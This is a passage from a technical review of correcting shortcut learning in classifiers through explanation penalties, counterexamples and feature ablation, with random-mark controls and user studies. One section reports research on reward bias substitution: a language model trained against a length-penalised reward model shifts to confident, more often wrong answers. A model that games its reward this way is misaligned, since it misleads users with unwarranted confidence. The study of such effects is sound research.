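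The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did badly in this comparison, with an AUC of 0.75. Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients doesn't help with complex features. But memory limits forced them to train that network in small batches, and they couldn't search widely for good settings. Ghitu and colleagues later got a clear improvement from a gradient penalty on the same collection, so the poor result was probably due to the settings.

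The shortcut would be dangerous if it made the network miss a cancer because of a patch beside it, but the collection has too few images of cancers with patches to test this reliably. When Plumb and colleagues corrected the same shortcut by editing the images, average precision on a balanced mix rose from 71.0 to 76.4. However, they also had to use edited images in that test, so the result may partly reflect how the network handles edited images.

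Rieger and colleagues also used their penalty to make a network rely more on a feature. The network predicted from the COMPAS dataset whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly classed 47% of the Black defendants and 22% of the white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network hardly changed this, with rates of 44% and 23%. Training the network to give more importance to race, and to combinations of race with other features, lowered the rates to 39% and 20%, with about the same accuracy.

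Other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two racial groups, and a network that knows a defendant's race can take that into account. Many people would mark race as irrelevant to reoffending, but in this case a correction that only removed the network's reliance on race would probably have left most of the unfairness in place.

### Written instructions in place of individual marks

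The biologist's single rule about agar was easy to turn into masks because the background could be readily separated from the leaf. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, presents a similar approach for less obvious cues. An expert writes a short description of each class, and a vision-language model applies it to individual images.

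The system first picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident. It makes an attribution map for each one with DeepLIFT-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the pixels, and groups the pixels that support the prediction into several clusters. GPT-4o receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description, and generates an assessment of whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt turns this assessment into a yes or no. The rejected clusters become the mask for a gradient penalty.

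Choosing confident predictions is likely to reveal more shortcuts than choosing the uncertain ones that CAIPI usually chooses. In one test, the researchers added hospital tags to half of the healthy knee X-rays and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Of the images with the most confident predictions, 56% contained a tag. Random selection would have given 25%, and choosing the images with the most uncertain predictions would have given 2%.

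The correction raised accuracy on the worst group of knee images by 16 points without lowering overall accuracy. The choice of vision-language model made a difference:

| Model that judged the clusters | Rejected clusters that contained a tag | Gain on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The middle column doesn't count tags that the model failed to reject, so GPT-5's 100% doesn't mean that it found every tag. The GPT-4o-mini result is a little puzzling because the classifier improved even though more than half of the clusters GPT-4o-mini rejected had no tag in them. Perhaps a minority of correct marks is enough, or some of the gain comes from the additional training.

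The method also improved performance on the worst group in skin images with real bandages. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything outside the lesion, including areas without a bandage. Koebler and colleagues see this as an advantage because it also removes cues that nobody thought to describe, such as shadows and reflections. It would be a disadvantage for any condition where the surrounding skin helps with diagnosis.

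Eighteen people with data science experience agreed with the vision-language model's choice of clusters 88% of the time. But both the people and the model were judging whether a highlighted area looked relevant, so a vision-language model would approve an unfaithful map just as a person would, and it would do so faster and on many more images.

### Striking out internal features

Some cues are too spread out to mark in the input. A biography can reveal a person's gender through pronouns, first names, a women's college or a mention of a husband, and masking one of these leaves the others. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a person to remove such cues from inside the model instead.

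The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using real biographies, but chose only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted the label. The classifiers used the internal activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. To interpret this activity, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break it down into a few active features at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or type of word.

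The next step is very similar to occlusion. The effect of an internal feature a is the change in the classifier's loss m when the feature is set to zero:

$$\text{effect}(a) = m(x \text{ with } a = 0) - m(x)$$

Testing thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each feature's effect from gradients. This left 67 important features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers read text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to a person's profession, for instance because the feature promoted words associated with women. They switched those features off and retrained the final layer on the same biased biographies.

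The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so there were four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Marked features off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
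| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The corrected classifiers did almost as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, although every biography they were trained on still had the shortcut. Switching off the same number of random features had no effect, so the improvement came from the choice of features. Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back. The original Pythia classifier's predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and the retrained classifier's predictions matched it 52.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, by contrast, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" after ordinary retraining. The results may differ because Marks and colleagues removed dozens of related features at once and then retrained only the last layer, which could use only the remaining features.

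However, the annotators were the researchers themselves, who had built gender into the data as the shortcut and so knew what to look for. The method doesn't require this knowledge, and almost anyone would see that a feature that responds to "she" doesn't belong in a profession classifier. Signs of a portable scanner in a pneumonia classifier would be harder to judge.

Marks and colleagues also note that people may interpret the same feature differently, and that an autoencoder doesn't capture all of a model's activity. A person can't remove a shortcut in the part the autoencoder misses. The method also needs a suitable autoencoder for each model, and training one takes a lot of compute.

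## Experiments with random, wrong and incomplete corrections

A model can improve after a correction for reasons that have nothing to do with what the person marked. An explanation penalty restrains a model in general, much as weight decay does, and counterexamples add training data. To find out whether the content of the marks matters, several groups have repeated correction experiments with random, wrong or incomplete marks. Their results help to separate four ways in which a correction can fail:

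- The score misses a feature that the model relies on, so nobody marks it.
- The score gives a false alarm, and the correction removes a feature that the model should use.
- The model satisfies the penalty but still relies on the marked feature.
- The model gives up the marked feature and relies on another spurious feature instead.

### Correcting one of two tags

The earlier classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.9 when either of two hospital tags is visible and 0.2 when neither is. Both tags have occlusion scores of 0, but a radiologist who knows about tag A from experience might mark it anyway. A penalty on the square of its score would start at 0, so retraining would have nothing to reduce and the classifier would keep using both tags.

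Marking tag B as well doesn't help if the software still hides one tag at a time, because each score is 0 and the penalty is 0² + 0² = 0. If the software hides both tags together, the score is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.49. Retraining can reduce that penalty only by bringing the outputs with and without the tags closer together. The plain occlusion penalty of Kennedy and colleagues adds up a separate score for each group name, so it could miss a model's reliance on group names when a post contains two and either one is enough to produce the same output.

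Counterexamples have the same problem. A copy of a pneumonia image with only tag A changed still has tag B, so the classifier still gives it a pneumonia probability of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.11 (the negative logarithm of 0.9). Copies with only tag B changed don't help either, because they still have tag A. A copy with both tags changed gets a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61, so retraining has a large error to reduce.

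In a linear classifier, correcting one tag can even increase the reliance on the other. The support vector machine from the CAIPI example now has three features (lungs, tag A and tag B), each +1 in pneumonia patients and −1 in healthy ones. Its weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{lung}} + w_A + w_B \ge 1$$

and a counterexample repeats this condition with a minus sign in front of each changed feature. The smallest weights that satisfy all the conditions are:

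| Counterexamples added | Lungs | Tag A | Tag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tag A changed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both tags changed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lungs changed by mistake | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Correcting tag A alone removes its weight but raises tag B's from a third to a half. Correcting both together leaves only the lungs.

The last row shows what a false alarm can do. Suppose missingness bias gives a healthy-looking part of the lung a high score, and the radiologist marks it as irrelevant. Counterexamples with altered lungs and unchanged labels then teach the classifier to ignore the lungs and rely entirely on the tags. In practice the marks would cover only part of the lungs, so the classifier would still shift toward the tags, but by less.

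### Satisfying a penalty without giving up the feature

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether a penalty changes what a model relies on or only what its explanation looks like. They trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. The penalty pushed the attention in the network's top layer towards those words, and the chance that a marked word ranked above an unmarked one rose from 35.6% to 78.6%.

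But attribution methods that follow information through all the layers showed little change. The same figure rose from 59.0% to 64.5% by one method and fell from 58.5% to 58.4% by another. This is probably because the lower layers had already mixed in information from the unmarked words, which a penalty on the top layer couldn't prevent.

The classifiers still did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one set of film reviews, the average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer training runs went badly. The penalty therefore helped, but apparently not by making the classifiers rely more on the marked words. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a close match using attention from all the layers, the results of the other attribution methods did change, and F1 fell on every test set. People's marks may leave out words that are useful evidence. Other studies of marked text have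 had mixed results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites several that found gains, some on unfamiliar data, and one in which the marks did not necessarily help on such data.

However, a disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that the reliance remains. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues used the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to correct a network trained on digits with planted squares. The share of the explanation that fell on the square's area dropped from 23.1% to 0 for gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Yet the corrected network got 98.8% of the test digits right, the same as a network that had never seen the squares. LIME's remaining highlight was therefore probably a false alarm, and an annotator who trusted it would have kept correcting a network that no longer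 had the problem.

An occlusion penalty is harder to satisfy by moving the computation to a lower layer, since it uses the model's final output. But the model could instead learn to respond to the mask, as in the following hypothetical example. Suppose engineers penalise the joint score of the two tags and always replace them with grey patches. The classifier could learn to respond to grey patches as it does to tags. It would then output 0.9 with either tags or grey patches, and 0.2 with ordinary empty corners. The joint score would be 0 when grey patches replace the tags, as the penalty requires, but still 0.7 when ordinary background replaces them.

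Networks can detect masks, and some have classified masked photographs as crossword puzzles. Engineers can make a network less likely to rely on the mask by varying what replaces the tag and by putting patches on images that never had one. They can check for this reliance by computing the score again with a replacement not used in training.

### Random marks in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about pictures. Models often guess from the question alone. If most "how many" questions in the training data have the answer "two", a model can do well on them without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by making different answers common in the training and test sets.

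Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised test accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model to make its answer more sensitive, as measured by gradients, to the regions of the picture that people consider relevant. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with useless importance scores. In one version they inverted the human scores, which trained the model to rely on the irrelevant regions. In two others they used random scores, either drawn once and kept fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The uncorrected model got 40.1% of the test questions right.

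| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the rows are negligible, so the human marks contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training goal made it harder for the model to memorise which answers are common. This is supported by the fact that HINT with human marks lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9% on the training set, and from 64.4% to 61.3% on a related dataset in which the common answers stay the same. They then tried a penalty that needs no marks and pushes the score of every answer towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% accuracy.

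The human marks did affect the explanations somewhat. With HINT, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions about 30% of the time, which is poor but better than with the useless marks. An annotator looking at the maps could have concluded that the corrections were working, even though the accuracy gain came from something else.

This is strong evidence about HINT and SCR, but its implications for corrections in general are less clear. The shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the wording of the questions. The marks were on the pictures, so none of them identified the spurious feature, which may be why their position made no difference. When corrections can target the shortcut, random ones can be useless or harmful. Marks and colleagues got no benefit from switching off random internal features, and a random teacher reduced Bender and colleagues' classifier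 to chance.

The human marks may also have been faulty. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the object detectors in these systems often miss or misidentify the relevant object, so the systems cannot learn from a mark on it. Matching marks to objects by position also makes neighbouring objects count as relevant. In the training data of one dataset, GQA, this raised the average number of supposedly relevant objects per question from 2.6 to 5.4.

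### Human marks that beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, set out to find a training method that would pass the random-mark test. They combined the usual training on answers with four further objectives:

- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it can see only the important objects.
- Uncertainty: when it can see only the unimportant objects, it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
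- Invariance: the unimportant objects should have importance scores near zero.
- Alignment: the model's importance scores should resemble the human ones.

Two of the four hide objects and check the output, so they train the model directly on masked inputs. The other two use importance scores, for which the researchers tried gradients and several masking methods, including leave-one-out scores. To their surprise, plain gradients worked best when all the methods used a similar amount of computation.

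One control was the full method with random marks. The other used no marks and trained the model to answer correctly with random objects hidden, which shows how much of the benefit comes from the model getting used to hidden objects. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose mix of answers differs from that in the training data.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
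| Random objects hidden, no marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Full method, real marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| Full method, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Real marks helped on all three datasets and random marks made the model worse than no marks, so the content of the marks mattered here. Accuracy on familiar questions also rose, which answers Shrestha and colleagues' objection that HINT and SCR helped only by making the model worse elsewhere. Sufficiency alone raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 4.1 points, but a control that hid objects at random raised it by 2.3, so more than half of that gain required no marks.

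Only the marks in VQA-HAT came from people, who moved a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred picture they needed. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and the marks for GQA came from the program that generated its questions. The gain over the better of the two baselines without marks was 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The gain was smallest with the human marks, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

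#### When agreement with people goes with accuracy

Such gains are usually explained by the model learning to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Ying and colleagues checked this on 4 million predictions from their CLEVR-XAI models by comparing whether the answer was right, how well the explanation agreed with the true marks, and how faithful the explanation was. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the highest-ranked objects and recording the change in the model's confidence.

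For the most faithful explanations, the predicted chance of a correct answer was about 90% when agreement was perfect and about 12.5% when it was as bad as possible. For the least faithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy, so an annotator who approves a plausible but unfaithful map learns almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

This is a correlation, and the measure of faithfulness depends on masking, so missingness bias could affect which explanations count as faithful. The averages also don't quite fit the researchers' view that the marks work by making faithful explanations more plausible. The model trained with all four objectives was the most accurate, but its explanations agreed less with the marks than the uncorrected model's did (a rank correlation of about 0.23 against 0.29).

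### Arbitrary and incomplete marks on planted squares

Friedrich and colleagues ran similar controls with the planted squares, using correct marks, arbitrary marks, and incomplete marks that covered only part of the square. The table gives the change in test accuracy on the digits, in percentage points, from the uncorrected network's 78.9%.

| Correction | Arbitrary marks | Incomplete marks | Correct marks |
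|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| Influence function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

The contextual decomposition penalty, which Rieger and colleagues used on skin images, did nearly as well with arbitrary marks as with correct ones. If only correct marks had been tested, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the annotator's knowledge. On pictures of clothing, arbitrary marks produced about two thirds of the improvement. By contrast, arbitrary marks made training collapse with the penalty based on influence functions (estimates of how training examples affect a model).

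Counterexamples passed the test with arbitrary marks but did badly with incomplete ones. On the clothing pictures, they gained only 3.4 points with incomplete marks, compared with 29.4 with correct ones. This is an experimental example of the two-tag problem. If a counterexample changes only half of the square, the other half still reveals the label, and the network can keep using it.

Incomplete marks on the digits hardly harmed the gradient penalty, which fits Ghitu and colleagues' finding that shrunken masks did little harm. Perhaps a network that learns to ignore part of a uniform square tends to ignore the rest. Two tags in different corners have much less in common, so the same may not hold for them.

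### Forbidding wrong reasons and teaching right ones

Even a penalty that works perfectly removes only one rule, and many other rules may still fit the labels. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that methods like the gradient penalty punish wrong reasons, which need not lead a model to the right one. They add that the penalty and the ordinary loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so training makes little progress.

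Their alternative is to mark the evidence that justifies the label and train in two alternating steps. In one step, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the other, it processes a copy of the image showing only the marked evidence, and an added layer learns to make the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the masked copy.

They tested this on very small training sets. One task was to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads. Another was to decide whether a triangle pointed up or down. To see whether the networks had learned the intended rule, the researchers then removed the animals' bodies or cut the triangles down to a vertical slice. The same rule still gives the right answer after these changes. The table shows average accuracy over 30 networks, each trained on 100 images with balanced classes.

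| Training | Heads without bodies | Slices of triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Marked evidence, two steps | 81.3% | 85.5% |

The gradient penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone, here or in a third task with photographs of two similar birds. The new method also did best when the researchers added squares to the training images but not the test images.

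The experiments support the argument, but they don't show that penalties are useless against shortcuts. Most of them had no planted shortcut, so there was no specific shortcut for a penalty to discourage. The researchers also chose the best of several learning rates for their own method, but used a single penalty strength on the drawings.

A model rewarded for using the right feature can still use the shortcut as well. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, HINT rewarded attention to the clothing and got 58.2% on the decoy clothing pictures, no better than the uncorrected model's 58.3%. The gradient penalty, which discourages attention to the square, reached 89.4%. Marks on the right feature and marks on the shortcut provide different information, so it makes sense to collect both where annotators can supply them. Ying and colleagues' method uses both and did better than any of its four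 objectives alone.

### Reliance that moves elsewhere

According to the linear example, correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces an image dataset to test this. Each picture shows an urban type of car, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck, on an urban or country background with an urban or country object beside it. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

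The test pictures let the researchers break each shortcut separately. They found that many existing correction methods reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other. Accuracy on the worst group does not show this because that group is normally the one in which neither cue matches. They report that their own method, which trains on edited versions of every known cue together, avoids the problem.

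They also found a shortcut in ImageNet that had gone largely unnoticed. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to all the test photographs cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A version trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. The evidence is mixed on whether this training shifted the model's reliance from texture to the watermark, because this version gained more on cartons but lost less accuracy overall (17.3 points, from a lower start of 60.1%).

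Friedrich and colleagues may have seen something similar in skin images. After they penalised reliance on the coloured patches, the heatmaps highlighted dark corners that nobody had suspected, so one round of correction wasn't enough. The network may have switched to the corners, or it may have used them all along while the patches dominated the heatmaps.

#### Shorter answers that are more often wrong

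The same thing can happen when engineers train a language model with a corrected reward model. Reward models often prefer long answers, and engineers commonly subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where R is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They ran the training four times for each of three strengths.

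As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so an evaluation that used only those questions would have missed the drop in accuracy on TriviaQA.

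Lamparth and colleagues think that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen, since all five reward models it tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging takes up tokens and lowers reward, so training a model to be brief discourages hedging in two ways. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the errors. Accuracy fell by much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the facts.

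A correction can also go too far. Fein and colleagues gave reward models pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and sometimes padded the correct one. An older model favoured the padded answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen the training data to remove that preference, and these models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

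Researchers usually score reward models on a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that such scores can't always reveal these failures. They construct four cases with identical results on the fixed set but different outcomes after training: one succeeds, one improves the answers but adds a new bias, one replaces the old bias with another, and one overcorrects. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Telling the cases apart requires examining the language model's answers after training and measuring other biases as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published correction studies they surveyed reported enough to do this.

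### Checks for a correction

A random-mark control requires only another training run. The random marks should match the real ones in number and size, and the penalty strength and weight decay should stay the same. Comparing real marks, random marks and no marks shows how much the annotator contributed. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data. A large drop is a warning sign, but some drop is normal after a successful correction because the shortcut helped on that data.

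Engineers should mask suspected cues together as well as separately, both before anyone marks them and after retraining. For the two tags, the score with both hidden matters most. After retraining, the engineers should measure it with a replacement that the model has not seen. A score near zero is reasonable evidence that the model no longer relies on these two tags, but a third cue could still be keeping the output high.

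The most direct check is a test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For two tags, it needs images with both, with only A, with only B and with neither, and pneumonia should be equally common in all four groups. If healthy patients with only tag B get more false alarms than before the correction, the reliance has moved from A to B. Measures of whether a model is "right for the right reasons" are a poor substitute. Across Ying and colleagues' models on CLEVR-XAI, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted questions, and adding three such measures to the prediction did not improve the correlation (0.85).

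A hospital can make such a test set by digitally removing or swapping the tags, but the images will still contain traces of its scanner and image compression. Images from another hospital differ in those traces as well as in the tags, but they also come from different patients, so a lower score on them may have causes other than the shortcut.

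## Studies with human participants

Programs or researchers supplied most of the corrections described so far. In a hospital, a radiologist would have to notice the spurious feature, mark it accurately and decide whether to trust the retrained model. Several groups have studied these steps with ordinary participants. None set out to test occlusion, so their results apply to it only indirectly, and how closely they apply depends on what the participants saw.

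### How explanations and corrections affect trust

In their paper on the CAIPI algorithm, Teso and Kersting also describe a questionnaire they gave to 17 students on an introductory deep learning course. The students watched three scripted sessions, each with five rounds, in which a machine learned to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. An image was positive if both top corners were white. The sessions used the same images, labels and predictions, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones, and differed only in their explanations. The first session had no explanations. In the second, highlights marked the two pixels that supposedly mattered most, and from the fourth round onwards these were the two top corners. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners.

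| Share of students who answered "yes" | No explanation | Highlights reached the rule | Highlights did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The number of students who believed in the rule rose from 6 to 11 and then fell to 2. The first row is more surprising, because the predictions were identical in all three sessions and the highlights still changed what students thought of them. That reaction is sensible, since two right answers in a row could easily be luck.

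Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations drive trust appropriately. All 17 students saw all three sessions, so part of the effect may come from the contrast between sessions. A bigger problem is that the highlights were invented. The students would have trusted the second session just as much if the highlights had been unrelated to the machine's computation, so the questionnaire measures how people respond to a plausible explanation. The students also only watched the sessions and made no corrections themselves.

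Making corrections may itself affect trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 107 crowd workers reviewed the output of a simulated face detector, which drew boxes around faces and was right on 80% of the images in each of three rounds. Some participants only judged each result right or wrong, while others also deleted false boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, although it never changed.

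The abstract's claim that giving interactive feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy is stronger than this experiment's statistics support. The effect on trust was not significant, and the effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050, which the researchers count as not significant). The people who edited boxes did give a significantly more negative answer when asked how the system had changed over the rounds. Across all participants, estimates of the system's accuracy also fell between the first round and the third. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

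In the other two experiments, a naive Bayes classifier decided whether a textbook excerpt was about computer science or history, and the screen highlighted the five words that contributed most. To give people something to correct, the researchers had reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. Some participants gave no feedback, some judged the decision, and some edited the list of words. The type of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. This time people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

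Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference lies in how subjective the task is. A face is either inside the box or not, so each correction reminds people of an obvious error, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system their own view. That may be right, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, one used images and a simulated system, while the other used text and a real classifier.

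The word lists are probably the closest thing to occlusion in these studies. Naive Bayes adds one contribution per word to the log-odds of a class, so deleting a word changes the log-odds by exactly that contribution. If the screen ranked words by their contributions, an occlusion score in log-odds would have given the same list.

In both kinds of task, people saw a trend even though the system had not changed. A radiologist's impression that a classifier has improved since the last round of corrections is therefore poor evidence that it has.

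### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

People have to notice that a model relies on a spurious feature before they can correct it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each classifier, participants saw photographs of four breeds, each with the classifier's prediction and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) or integrated gradients. Participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

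With two of the three kinds of heatmap, the median rating on a five-point scale fell from 4 for a normal classifier to 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. The drop is considerable, and with the first two methods most people leaned towards the right decision, although the researchers stress that participants did not convincingly reject the second classifier and that some recommended it. Everyone saw some kind of heatmap, so we can't tell how people would have done with the predictions alone.

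Participants were much firmer about a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They said they had relied mainly on its predictions, which were visibly wrong. Predictions don't usually reveal a shortcut this way, because a classifier that uses one tends to be right on familiar images.

The heatmaps did contain the relevant information. In a separate computation, the researchers took a bird-or-dog classifier that relied on the background and compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map. In the more lenient of two versions, similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. LIME, the method most similar to occlusion among the 15, scored 0.88, but participants never saw its maps.

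#### Three measures of detection

The 2020 study left open what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) addressed this question in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using a set of measures and a larger group of participants.

They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a classifier used the shortcut, they added it to images the classifier had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. This test reverses occlusion by adding the feature instead of removing it. They counted a classifier as spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched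 less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

Write $E_s$ and $E_n$ for the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal classifier, $x^+$ for an image with the tag, $x^-$ for the same image without it, and g for an ideal map that highlights only the tag. S is a standard measure of visual similarity between two pictures. The three measures are:

$$\text{known signal} = S\big(E_s(x^+),\, g\big)$$

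$$\text{cause for concern} = S\big(E_s(x^-),\, E_n(x^-)\big)$$

$$\text{false alarm} = S\big(E_n(x^+),\, E_s(x^+)\big)$$

A high known-signal score is good, because it means the map points to the tag when the tag is there and the classifier uses it. A high cause-for-concern score is bad, because it means the spurious classifier's maps look just like a normal classifier's on ordinary images, so a person who has only such images gets no warning. A high false-alarm score is also bad, because it means a normal classifier's map looks as if it came from a classifier that relies on the tag.

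The researchers treat similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Heatmap | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

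Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, was best at highlighting a known tag but worst on the other two measures. For the blurred background, known-signal scores on the same X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21, so even someone looking for that shortcut could hardly see it in the maps.

The cause-for-concern scores are hard to interpret. On the researchers' scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two classifiers' maps did differ on ordinary images. But a radiologist could not normally use that difference as a warning, because they would have only one classifier, and the maps of two normal classifiers might differ just as much.

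All four methods use gradients, and the study did not test occlusion. The cause-for-concern problem should apply to occlusion too, because it can't cover a tag that isn't in the image. If the audited images all come from a hospital without tags, every patch may get a reasonable score. Occlusion ought to do better on false alarms than the gradient methods do. If adding the tag rarely changes a normal classifier's prediction, covering it should usually have little effect too, apart from the effect of the mask itself.

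#### What 200 people did with the explanations

In the user study, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept specified in advance; or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

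| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who did not know about the shortcut did not reject the spurious classifier with any of the explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for finding the shortcut. Even among participants who did know, only those given TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV had an advantage because someone must name the tag as a concept before the method can score it, so participants only had to read the score.

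The table does show some doubt among people who were not told. Each explanation lowered their median for the spurious classifier from 4 to 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With influential training images, the normal classifier also got a 3, so those people may just have become more sceptical in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal classifier stayed at 4. The explanations may therefore have made people suspicious without showing them what was wrong. That would not be enough for a correction, because an annotator has to mark something specific.

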